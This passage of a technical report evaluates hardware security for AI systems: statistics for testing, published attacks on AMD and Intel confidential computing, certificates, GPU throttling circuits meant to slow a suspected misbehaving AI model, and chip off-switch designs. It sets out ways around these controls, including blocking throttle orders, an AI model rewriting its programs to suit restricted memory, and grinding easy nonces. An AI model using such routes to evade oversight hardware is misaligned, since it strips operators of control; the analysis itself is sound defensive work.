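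The number of trials depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose that attackers copy the key from the software service in 5% of attempts and from the chip in 2% (invented rates). The usual formula for the number of trials in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist at 5%. The value 0.84 gives an 80% chance, known as the power of the test, of detecting a difference that does exist. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.02, this gives

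n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0196) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

The evaluator needs about 585 trials per condition, or 1,170 altogether. With 144 per condition, the chance of detecting this difference would be less than one in three. Large effects need far fewer trials, so 36 per condition were enough to detect the fall from 22.2% to zero in the key-theft comparison. To show only that the chip's failure rate is below 1%, by the rule of three, the evaluator needs 300 trials with no failures.

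Attacks that go through the agent are cheap to test. Sambrook and Sovio spent $3.79 on model fees for their entire evaluation. But running the same 12 scenarios 49 times each would give 588 trials and very little new information. The additional trials should use different attacks, including some that try to avoid the checks. Sambrook and Sovio identify one way to do this. If an operator also connects the agent's key directly to ordinary tools such as Git, an agent that can run commands could get a signature from the keystore without passing any of the checks. They advise operators to use a separate key for those tools.

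## How well real hardware resists attack

None of the attacks in Sambrook and Sovio's experiment reached a real chip, so their results give no information about h, the share of attempts on the covered path in which the attacker breaks the hardware. Most evidence on h comes from researchers who attack commercial products and publish what they find, but they seldom report h. A typical paper shows that an attack works on one or two machines in a laboratory, so an evaluator has to judge which real attackers could repeat it and on how many machines.

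Six facts about each attack help show how well hardware resists it: the access the attacker needs, the cost of the equipment, how often the attack succeeds, what the attacker gains, whether breaking one device exposes others, and whether a fix exists.

### Four attacks from 2025 and 2026

The Fabricked attack defeats SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for virtual machines, without physical access to the server. The root of trust in an AMD server chip is a small security processor that runs only firmware signed by AMD. When the server starts, this processor fills in a table that records who may use each page of memory. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED* that malicious start-up firmware could divert some of these writes, so the table no longer kept the hypervisor out. AMD's design assumes the start-up firmware may be hostile, so SEV-SNP is supposed to stop this kind of attack.

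TEE.fail and DDRop both use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. In TEE.fail, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded encrypted data on its way to memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that the researchers built a dictionary matching encrypted values to their contents, which works for data with few possible values. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use the recorded traffic to extract keys, including attestation keys that help compromise confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs.

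In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) dropped some writes to memory, so the processor kept using old data. On Intel TDX, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and it passed remote attestation. The encryption on these servers keeps memory secret but does not verify that it is current. Rollback attacks exploit the same weakness on disk.

In the fourth case, a demonstration in October 2026, Eclypsium altered a model's weights in the memory of an NVIDIA platform. Eclypsium sells protection for data-centre equipment. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. A measurement taken when the model loaded would not reveal a change made afterwards.

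| | Fabricked | TEE.fail | DDRop | Eclypsium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent | An NVIDIA computing platform |
| Access needed | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | Physical access and control of the operating system kernel | One brief physical visit, then control of the host's software | Network access to an auxiliary or management processor, with certain protections off |
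| Equipment | None | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts | None reported |
| Reliability | 100% reported | About three minutes per attack | Basic step works every time; reading a victim's memory works on half of attempts | Under a minute per attack |
| Attacker's gain | Reads and changes protected memory, forges attestation | Extracts keys, including attestation keys | On TDX, reads protected memory and forges attestation | Changes the model's answers |
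| Effect beyond one machine | Repeatable on every unpatched server the attacker runs | A stolen attestation key can sign false reports elsewhere | One interposer per server, but a forged report can deceive any distant customer | Repeatable on machines with the same settings |
| Fix | Firmware updates | None planned by AMD | No simple software patch | Turn on memory access protections |

Physical attacks have quickly become affordable. Earlier researchers put the price of a set-up for watching memory traffic at about $170,000, whereas the TEE.fail team used second-hand equipment and simple soldering irons. Battering RAM, a related attack, uses a $50 interposer that works only with DDR4 memory (The Hacker News, 2025). DDRop works with the newer DDR5.

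The $159 cost of DDRop excludes research and assembly. But De Meulemeester and colleagues published the circuit designs and firmware, so a later attacker need not repeat the research. An estimate of h based on the inventors' costs would therefore be too low.

### What the success rates mean

Fabricked's figure comes from Tom's Hardware, which reports that the attack is fully deterministic. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) gives more detail about a later attack, Mior, reporting that it worked in all 1,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the attack's failure rate on the tested system is probably below 0.3%.

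All 1,000 attempts ran on one processor model, the EPYC 9135. The team believes the two previous generations of AMD chips may also be vulnerable but lacked suitable equipment to test them. For an owner of older chips, 1,000 successes on one model count as a single piece of evidence, and a few attempts on each of ten models would have been more useful.

DDRop's 50% success rate applies only to switching a victim's virtual machine into a debugging mode that exposes its memory. If attempts are independent and failures don't alert anyone, an attacker has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Switching to debugging mode this way works only in TDX's default memory-protection mode, but forging a measurement also works in the stronger mode.

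Eclypsium ran its demonstration with the relevant protections off, so it resembles an attack on a software baseline and does not give a value for h. An NVIDIA spokesperson said that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Repeating it with those protections on would test that claim. The demonstration also raises the question of how many of an evaluator's own machines have the protections on. If a tenth of them don't, h is at least 10% for an attacker who can reach all of them over the network.

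### How patches change the estimate

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for Fabricked on AMD's main server processors. AMD released the fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025 and published the notice in April 2026. The notice also gives the minimum firmware versions that should appear in an attestation report, so a customer can refuse to send model weights to a server without the fix.

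The Mior attack (*Mior*, 2026) targets the same start-up step. It again changes the routing inside the processor, this time sending the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attackers control. The Fabricked fix does not stop it. AMD dates its security firmware for Mior to 12 August 2026, with a further update for server makers planned for December. A customer with a vulnerable Zen 5 server who installed the Fabricked fix the day it was released therefore remained exposed to Mior for more than eight months. The public learned about Mior only in November.

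Other attacks have followed this pattern. In *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the hypervisor changes the routing so that the security processor writes values the attacker chose. This is a confused deputy attack on the root of trust. *SKYFALL*, a paper for a 2027 conference, exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for a different group of flaws, which leak data through the processor's cache.

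An evaluator therefore needs two estimates of h for a hostile administrator: one for an administrator who only repeats published attacks, and one for an administrator who can find or buy new flaws. The first depends mainly on whether the server has the fixes. A fully patched server is much less reassuring in the second case, because several research teams found new ways into SEV-SNP within about a year, and a well-funded attacker could presumably do the same without publishing.

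### Why counting vulnerabilities does not give h

A longer list of published vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily mean weaker hardware, because h is the share of attempts that succeed, and a count of flaws doesn't measure that. A chip with 50 flaws, all fixed on every machine, might have an h near zero, while a chip with one flaw that works every time and has no fix has an h near 1 for anyone able to exploit it.

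The count also depends on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. Schlüter and colleagues first considered studying Intel's processors as well, but Intel's check on memory routing is proprietary and undocumented. They chose AMD because it offered documentation, open-source code and firmware they could analyse. AMD's list of vulnerabilities grew as a result, but this doesn't show whether Intel's check is better. Openness can lower h in the long run, since AMD could fix Fabricked only after somebody found it.

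A simple count of flaws gives a minor flaw as much weight as a complete break, and AMD (2026) lists flaws in a February bulletin with severity scores as low as 1.8 out of 10. But severity scores are also a poor guide for confidential computing, because the scoring system, CVSS, gives a lower score to an attack that requires administrator privileges. This makes sense for ordinary software, whose administrator can already do almost anything, but not for SEV-SNP, which is designed to keep the administrator out.

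Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that gives the host access to a protected virtual machine's memory, has a severity score of only 5.9. AMD counted harm to the data's integrity but not to its confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues report that they could read the victim's memory. StackWarp, another attack on SEV-SNP, scores 4.6. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), it lets a hostile host run code inside a protected virtual machine and recover a private key from a single faulty signature.

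The number of listed vulnerabilities also depends on the vendor's scope, because a vendor may leave out attacks it never promised to stop.

### Attacks that the vendor does not promise to stop

AMD does not plan to fix TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, and Intel takes the same position on its products. Both companies also place DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

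These statements define what the vendors have promised customers, but they aren't evidence that h is low. An attack counts towards h if the attacker named in the claim could carry it out, even if the vendor considers it out of scope. When a chip licence is meant to restrain the chip's owner, the attacker normally has physical access. For model weights on a rented server, physical access depends on who can get into the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians and contractors, people who handle equipment in transit, and authorities who can compel access. KU Leuven (2025) says that Battering RAM leaves no trace, so inspecting the server afterwards may not reveal the attack.

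Guards and locked racks can keep the number of attempted physical attacks low. An evaluator should credit that benefit to the building's security rather than the chip, because the same chip would lose it in an unguarded building.

Evaluators can also easily miscount out-of-scope attacks when they apply the added-protection formula. Suppose SEV-SNP stops a hostile administrator, who then installs an interposer and reads the weights anyway. An evaluator could count this as a break of the hardware, in h, or as displacement, in d. Either choice works, but counting the attack in both terms exaggerates the risk, and counting it in neither leaves it out.

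Vendors sometimes fix attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that might let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD considers the attack outside the SEV-SNP threat model but issued firmware updates as an extra layer of defence. An evaluator therefore has to check whether each physical attack has been fixed instead of assuming that none have.

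### What certificates contribute

Two formal schemes are meant to describe resistance to attack before anyone publishes a successful attack. One is the Common Criteria, an international standard under which accredited laboratories evaluate security products. The laboratory looks for possible attacks and scores the effort each one takes, called its attack potential. In version 3.1 of the evaluation method, the score is the sum of points for five factors.

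The table applies this scale to DDRop. The scores are rough and for illustration only. They are based on the assumptions that inventing the attack took experts in several fields more than six months, and that someone with the published designs could rebuild it within two weeks.

| Factor | Range of points | Inventing DDRop | Repeating DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 19 | 2 |
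| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded) | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity for access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built types) | 7 | 4 |
| Total | | 35 | 10 |

An attack that scores fewer than 10 points needs only "basic" attack potential, and one that scores 25 or more is "beyond high". A product passes the most demanding level of vulnerability analysis only if the laboratory can find no practical attack that scores below 25. On these assumptions, publishing DDRop lowered the attack's rating from "beyond high" to just above "basic", although the hardware had not changed. Laboratories that evaluate smart cards score the discovery of an attack separately from its later use.

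FIPS 140-3 is a standard that the United States and Canada use for cryptographic modules, which are the components that hold keys and perform encryption. It has four levels:

- Level 1 requires approved cryptography and ordinary production-quality parts.
- Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings that show damage.
- Level 3 adds stronger enclosures and requires the module to erase unprotected secrets if someone opens a cover. It also requires protection against, or testing under, abnormal voltage and temperature.
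- Level 4 requires the module to detect and respond to intrusion from any direction, and to resist attempts to disturb its operation.

A program with no special hardware can obtain a FIPS Level 1 certificate, so "FIPS-certified" alone does not mean that a product has a hardware root of trust. The levels also describe protective features more than the effort needed to defeat them. A FIPS laboratory mainly checks that the module meets a list of requirements, while a Common Criteria laboratory at the higher levels also tries to break the product.

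A certificate is good evidence that an independent laboratory examined a particular version of a product, within a defined boundary, and found that it met the stated requirements. A demanding Common Criteria certificate makes it reasonable to assume a low h for attackers with few resources who use methods known at the time. Neither scheme produces a probability. A certificate for a server's TPM provides no evidence about the TEE in the same server's main processor.

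Laboratories can miss flaws for a long time. *EUCLEAK*, a 2024 paper by Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab, described a flaw in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon that allowed someone with physical access and measuring equipment to extract a signing key. Laboratories had missed the flaw for 14 years, in about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

A certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory tested, so an operator who installs a security fix may be running an uncertified version, at least for a while. For estimating h, running the fixed version is usually better evidence of protection than having a certificate for the old one.

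### Stating h as a range

The evidence is too thin to support a single value of h, but it supports rough ranges for specific attackers. The next table gives these ranges for a current AMD server with SEV-SNP that must keep a customer's model weights secret. Each range assumes the attacker already has the access described. The ranges are judgements based on the attacks above, and another evaluator could reasonably choose different ones.

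| Attacker | Range for h | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user who can only send text | 0–1% | All the SEV-SNP attacks above need control of the host |
| Administrator who repeats published attacks, all fixes installed | 0–20% | The fixes close the known flaws, but Skyfall found gaps in earlier ones |
| Administrator who repeats published attacks, an important fix missing | 90–100% | Fabricked and Mior worked every time in the laboratory |
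| Administrator who can find or buy new flaws | 10–100% | Researchers have repeatedly found new flaws in patched systems |
| Administrator who can also install an interposer | 50–100% | TEE.fail affects SEV-SNP, and AMD plans no fix |

The range for the fourth attacker is so wide that an operator who faces one can't honestly claim either that the hardware will resist the attack or that it will fail.

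A fleet of servers usually includes some machines without the latest fixes, so an evaluator may need to combine two estimates:

h = u + (1 − u)z

Here u is the share of servers that lack an important fix, and z is the chance that the attacker has an unpublished attack that works on the rest. The formula assumes that a published attack always works on an unpatched server. Suppose u is between 10% and 30% and z is between 5% and 30% (invented figures). Then h is between 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5% and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 51%. Patching every server would lower h to between 5% and 30%.

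The operator can measure u by collecting firmware versions, but has to estimate z by judgement, considering how often outsiders have found new flaws and how much the attacker could spend. The operator should date the estimate of z, because a new paper can change it suddenly.

### When one flaw breaks many machines

An unpublished flaw usually affects many servers at once. StackWarp affects AMD processors from the first Zen generation to the fifth, so an attacker who knew about it before the fixes could have used it on many machines. A z of 10% is therefore closer to a 10% chance that every server of that type is vulnerable than to a prediction that a tenth of them will fail.

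Suppose an operator has 100 servers, each with a 1% chance of failing under attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one server fails is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the chance that all of them fail is practically zero. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, there is a 1% chance that every server fails and a 99% chance that none does.

Whether independent failures or a shared flaw is worse depends on what the servers protect. If every server holds a copy of the same model weights, a thief needs to break only one. The thief's chance of success is 63% if the servers fail independently, compared with 1% if all the servers fail together or not at all. If the servers enforce a limit on how much computing power their owner can use, one failure in 100 hardly matters, but losing all 100 at once removes the limit.

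Using hardware from two makers adds less protection when the same attacks work on both. Suppose an operator splits a decryption key between an Intel server and an AMD server so that an attacker has to break both, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1%. But TEE.fail affects both makers' products, and so does DDRop, to differing degrees. If half of each server's 10% comes from a shared weakness, the chance of losing both rises to about 5.3%. Interposer attacks need someone to install a device, so tighter control over who can reach the memory slots would lower the shared risk for both servers.

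## What can be learned when the hardware is only modelled

Many of the hardware controls proposed for AI chips exist only as models. Without a physical chip to attack, researchers cannot measure h, the share of attempts in which the attacker breaks the hardware. A model can still show whether a control works as intended, how quickly it acts and how much of the chip it would take up.

### Kinds of model

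A written design describes a device's parts and what each should do. An idealised mathematical model reduces the device to a few assumptions, for example that nobody can forge a signature, and lets its author prove what follows from them. A functional emulator is a program that returns the same outputs as the device, as SoftHSMv2 did in the signing-key experiment. A cycle-level simulator estimates how many clock cycles a chip would need to run a program. A register-level simulation runs the detailed circuit description from which engineers will make the chip. An FPGA prototype loads that description into a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

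| Kind of model | Correct function | Speed and response time | Area | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written design | By argument only | Rough estimates | Estimate from counting parts | Mistakes in turning the design into circuits, and all physical attacks |
| Idealised mathematical model | Proof, if the assumptions hold | Usually nothing | Nothing | Whatever the assumptions exclude, typically leakage, induced faults and tampering |
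| Functional emulator | Yes, for the inputs tested | Nothing | Nothing | Real timing, leakage, induced faults, tampering, manufacturing errors |
| Cycle-level simulator | Partly | Yes, within the simulator's error | Nothing | The same, apart from timing, plus any difference between the simulator and the real chip |
| Register-level simulation | Yes, for the inputs tested | Exact number of clock cycles | Yes, after software converts the description into a circuit layout | Leakage, induced faults, tampering, manufacturing errors |
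| FPGA prototype | Yes, with real software running on it | Number of clock cycles, though the clock is slower | Rough estimate | Manufacturing errors, and physical weaknesses of the final chip |

An FPGA prototype comes closest to a real device, but physical attacks on it provide little evidence about the final chip, which will have the same logic in different transistors with a different layout. None of the six kinds of hardware model includes configuration errors, because a model has only the settings its author gave it. Eclypsium's attack on an AI model's weights worked only with certain memory protections off, and no hardware model could show how many owners leave them off.

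### A simulated throttle for AI chips

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that would slow an AI model down while it runs. The circuits are meant for cases where someone suspects a model is misbehaving but is not sure enough to shut down the whole chip.

The circuits restrict a GPU's memory. All the GPU's cores share a large on-chip store called the L2 cache, and each core has its own small memory, called shared memory. A language model uses these memories differently in the two phases of answering a request. In prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, and in decode it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

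Ma and Forzani, at Princeton University, tested ten possible restrictions in Accel-Sim, a cycle-level simulator set up to resemble NVIDIA's A100. They ran typical matrix calculations from each phase and selected four restrictions for further study. The table gives the performance loss when a throttle cuts a resource to one-eighth or, in the case of L2, makes the delay eight times as long.

| Throttle | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops | Time to settle in prefill |
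|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not reported |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Fewer shared-memory accesses | 63% | 17% | 0 | About 5,000 cycles |

None of the four throttles greatly slows both phases of a request, so an operator who wants to slow the whole request needs at least two. The throttles affected most non-AI programs much less. Of six such programs, including scientific and graphics work, only one slowed substantially, under the shared-memory throttle. By contrast, switching off some of the GPU's cores slowed nearly everything.

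The smaller cache takes longest to have its full effect because the throttle only stops new data from entering the closed part, and old data stays usable until the program replaces it. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds. (Ma and Forzani give about 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error.) These times start when the throttle's setting changes, so they exclude the time to notice a problem or to check the signature on an order to throttle, which Ma and Forzani expect to be the slowest part of triggering it.

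A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and the counts come from formulas. The smaller-cache throttle needs one bit for each of 16 sections of the cache, at each of 8 throttle levels, in each of 40 banks:

16 × 8 × 40 = 5,120

All four throttles together would need 26,200 flip-flops, which is tiny for a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The last row is zero because the shared-memory throttle stores no extra bits, but it still needs extra logic and wiring. The formulas do not give an area in square millimetres or show whether the additions would lower the chip's top clock speed.

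### How far to believe the simulator

*Accel-Sim* (Khairy, Shen and colleagues) introduced the simulator and compared its predicted running times with those of four real GPUs. The average error was 15% on one GPU and between 25% and 30% on the other three. On a separate set of machine-learning programs, it was 33%. All four GPUs were older than the A100.

Later tests include GPUs of the same generation as the A100. In *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an average simulation error of 32.5% on one of these, the A800. Correcting the simulated memory system with measurements from the real chip reduced the error only to 28.0%. Errors on individual programs can be much larger than the average. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) reports that on the RTX A6000, also from that generation, Accel-Sim was wrong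 by at least 100% on 10 of 143 programs and by 543% on the worst.

The throttling study compares two simulated runs, so a simulator error of 30% does not make the 80% figure wrong by 30%. If the simulator overestimates both running times by the same proportion, the errors cancel. *ACALSim* (2026), which describes a different simulator with an error of about 20% relative to a real A100, similarly says that design studies depend more on relative trends than on exact cycle counts.

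The errors may not cancel, though. Suppose the simulated running time is 30% too short without the throttle and 30% too long with it. A simulated performance loss of 80% would then correspond to a true loss of about 63%. With the errors reversed, the true loss would be about 89%. We can be fairly confident that the strongest throttles have a large effect, but we can't rank two throttles with simulated losses of 66% and 63%, because the difference is too small.

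Nobody can check the throttled runs directly, because no A100 with these circuits exists. *SimNet* (2021) notes that designers often use simulators to explore chips for which there is no hardware to compare. There is some reason to doubt the simulated L2 cache, on which three of the four throttles act. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues corrected the simulator for the H20, a newer GPU, replacing the L2 model brought the largest improvement, cutting the average error from 27.4% to 20.6%. The uncorrected version had given the H20 half its real number of L2 slices, the units that handle requests in parallel. An L2 throttle will slow a simulated chip with too few slices more than it would slow the real chip. Ma and Forzani assume 40 L2 banks for the A100, the same number that Wang, Zhou and colleagues found on the A800, so their simulation may have avoided this error.

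Ma and Forzani expect their results to carry over to newer GPUs because those also depend on L2 and shared memory. That seems plausible, but the simulator they used could not establish it. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the older version of Accel-Sim, scaled up to resemble an H100, had an average error of 46% on matrix programs from the same NVIDIA library that Ma and Forzani used. That version also could not represent the H100's dedicated unit for moving data.

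### Resistance to bypass was an assumption

Ma and Forzani call their throttling "non-bypassable". Their threat model includes an AI model with broad control of the host's software and a person with physical access to the chip. They assume that neither can alter the chip's circuits and that software cannot see or reach the throttle. When they later discuss circumvention, they cite this threat model as the reason nobody can bypass the throttle. They therefore assumed an h of zero, which no simulator result could have contradicted.

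The assumption is reasonable if the attacker can only run software and the finished chip has no path from software to the throttle. It is much harder to accept for all attackers with physical access, because some states have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits.

An attacker may also be able to leave the throttle intact and get around it:

- Something has to turn the throttle on. Ma and Forzani suggest either a detector on the chip or a signed message from an outside authority, and they accept that an attacker may try to block the message. If it never arrives, the chip keeps running at full speed.
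- The operator can change the shape of the work. In Ma and Forzani's own tests, a longer L2 delay slowed small batches of requests but had little effect on large ones. An operator facing only that throttle could group more requests together. Turning on a second throttle should counter this.
- The operator can use more chips. If each chip loses 80% of its speed, five throttled chips can do roughly the work of one at full speed, as long as the work divides well between them.
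- An AI model could rewrite its own programs to suit the restricted memory. Ma and Forzani argue that it would gain little, because the programs they tested already adapt to the available resources. They could test this in the simulator by having someone optimise a program for the throttled chip and measuring how much speed comes back.

Slowing a chip also does not necessarily reduce the number of successful attacks. Suppose a harmful task takes ten minutes on an unrestricted chip and 50 minutes on a throttled one. The throttle prevents the harm if the operator steps in after half an hour, but not if the operator takes two hours. The simulation measured how much slower the chip becomes, so an evaluator would have to find out separately how quickly operators respond.

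### Designs that exist on paper

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the design, mentioned earlier, that would scatter thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip. Each block controls some simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works like a dead man's switch:

1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authority that issues licences.
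2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. If the licence is genuine, the block adds to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops the function it controls.

Blocking messages doesn't help the attacker here, because a chip that receives no licence stops working. An honest owner who loses contact with the authority also loses the use of the chip, although Petrie suggests licences that last for days to allow time to restore the connection.

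*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, which adds a second processor, the guarantee processor, between an AI chip and everything it communicates with. This processor could check or enforce many kinds of rules, such as a limit on the computing power used to train one model. A sealed enclosure would surround both processors. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

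The case for both designs rests mainly on analysis.

| | Embedded off-switches | Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The chance that a nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. | Chips with the system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. |
| Argued | An attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits without damaging the chip. | An enclosure can protect the guarantee processor even from a state. |
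| Built | Other engineers have built the main ingredients, compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers. | A prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside. |

Petrie estimates the off-switch's space requirement from the roughly 9,000 logic gates that each block needs to verify a signature. The estimate leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences around the chip, but the total could double and still be only 1% of the chip's area.

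The security argument depends on the blocks failing independently. Suppose an attacker has one try at each of the 10,000 blocks and a 99% chance of disabling each one. The chance of disabling them all is 0.99^10,000, which is practically zero. But a logical error in a shared block design could defeat all the blocks at once, and so could theft of the authority's signing key. Petrie recognises both risks and suggests mixing several block designs on each chip and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

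One of these alternative designs, which uses no cryptography, shows how much a calculation can depend on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must contain the 50 bits specified by the nonce. After five years of monthly licences, an attacker who kept every licence might know half the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50. With a one-second delay per guess, trying all 2²⁵ combinations would take about a year, as Petrie also estimates.

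That estimate applies to a typical nonce. An attacker who could request a new nonce every second would do better to wait for an easy one. About one nonce in 6,500 would require no more than 12 unknown bits, which have at most 4,096 combinations. The whole attack would take about three hours. A strict limit on new nonces would prevent it, but a reader who saw only the one-year figure would not know that it depended on such a limit.

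Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, list 25 design goals for flexible guarantees, including resistance to invasive attacks, few false alarms and no backdoors. Listing these goals does not show that a finished system would meet them. One goal is to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years combines one to four years to change the leading chip designs with another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier use. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the proposal appeared, built-in systems would not have displaced older chips until between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

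Petrie and Aarne therefore also consider faster options, such as replacing the card that connects an accelerator to the network. They acknowledge that added parts may be easier for an attacker to separate from the AI chip than built-in ones. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues are confident that some version of the system is feasible, but they expect early versions may have to compromise on security. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a first version would have an h as low as that expected of the full design.

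### When the model follows only one branch

A model can also mislead when it supplies an input that would vary in the real world. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes programs for a trapped-ion experiment, in which electric fields hold charged atoms and lasers manipulate them. Before a program reaches the equipment, a safety filter runs it in a simulator. The filter compares each operation, such as setting a voltage, with limits set by the laboratory, and blocks the program if any operation exceeds a limit.

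The simulated photon counter always returns zero. Suppose a program applies a safe voltage if the count is zero and an excessive voltage otherwise. The simulator would run only the safe branch and would not detect the fault. On the real equipment, the program would apply the excessive voltage the first time the counter detected light.

The filter also scans each program's text and rejects programs that visibly branch on a photon count. Wang, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the same logic might get through if it were written less directly. They therefore limit the filter's guarantee to programs whose operations don't depend on measurements, as was the case for the calibration programs in their experiments.

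Running every branch is impractical for longer programs. A program with 20 measurements, each with two possible outcomes, can take 2²⁰ paths, or more than a million. If it repeats a step until a measurement gives the required result, the number of paths has no fixed limit.

Tests of a modelled security chip can have the same gap. If an emulator never reports a broken enclosure, an abnormal voltage or a failed random number generator, the code that should respond to those events never runs. An evaluator can list every real-world input that the model simulates and repeat the tests with each one set to an abnormal value. For the photon counter, this would mean rerunning each program with a count above zero. That would expose the excessive voltage in the example, but it could still miss a danger that appears only after a particular series of counts.

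### Finding the break-even point

Results from a model should be reported with the condition they depend on. For the throttle, a fair statement is "If nobody can alter the throttle or stop it from being triggered, simulation suggests it can cut prefill performance by about 80%." An evaluator can then work out how badly that condition would have to fail before the hardware stopped being useful.

Take the earlier invented example, in which 150 of 1,000 attempts succeed by the covered path and a third of blocked attackers get in by another route. Suppose that the hardware also causes 20 new failures per 1,000 attempts. Then A = 0.15, d = 1/3 and n = 0.02, and the formula for added protection becomes

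added protection = 0.15 × (1 − h) × 2/3 − 0.02 = 0.10(1 − h) − 0.02

If nobody breaks the hardware, it reduces successful attacks by 80 per 1,000 attempts. The reduction falls to 30 if attackers break the hardware half the time (h = 0.5), and reaches zero at h = 0.8. Above that, the operator would be safer without the hardware. At h = 1, it prevents no attacks and still causes the 20 new failures.

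For any values of the other three terms, the break-even point is

h = 1 − n / [A(1 − d)]

The other terms are often uncertain too, so it helps to see how far each one moves this point.

| Values (invented) | Break-even h |
|---|---|
| A = 0.15, d = 1/3, n = 0.02 | 0.8 |
| More displacement: d = 2/3 | 0.6 |
| More new failures: n = 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Better software baseline: A = 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Much better software baseline: A = 0.03 | 0 |

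In the last row, the hardware gives no benefit even if nobody breaks it. An evaluator who has only a model of the hardware can still measure A by attacking the software baseline, so that is a sensible place to start. If A is very small, the value of h hardly matters.

The evaluator only needs to judge whether h is above or below the break-even point, so a rough range can be enough. In the earlier AMD server example, h was between 0 and 20% for an administrator who repeats published attacks on a fully patched server, well below the break-even point of 80%. For an administrator who can find or buy new flaws, the range was 10% to 100%. That range includes the break-even point, so the calculation would not settle whether the hardware helps.

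For a chip that nobody has built, the main uncertainty may be whether the design has a flaw that lets attackers break every copy. The same formula applies here, with h as the chance of such a flaw. On expected gain alone, the hardware in this example is worth having if h is below 80%.

### Replacing assumptions with tests

Engineers can test some assumptions before a chip goes into production. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, simulated part of NVDLA, an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. They examined the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. Of 31 test requests, the module forwarded 30 without checking whether the sender had permission. It also accepted the remaining request, which used an address with no real destination.

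The cause was visible in the circuit description. The "ready to accept a request" signal was permanently on, and the request format had no field for the sender's privileges. Hasan and colleagues do not conclude that every chip containing NVDLA is vulnerable, because another part of the chip may block unauthorised requests before they reach this module. But a chip designer who knows about the gap can add the missing check before manufacture, when changes are far cheaper.

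The same kind of test could check the throttling study's assumption that software cannot reach the throttle. Once engineers have written the detailed circuit description, they can trace whether any value that software controls can influence the throttle's setting. Finding no such value would establish part of the assumption, but it would not rule out tampering by someone who physically alters the chip.

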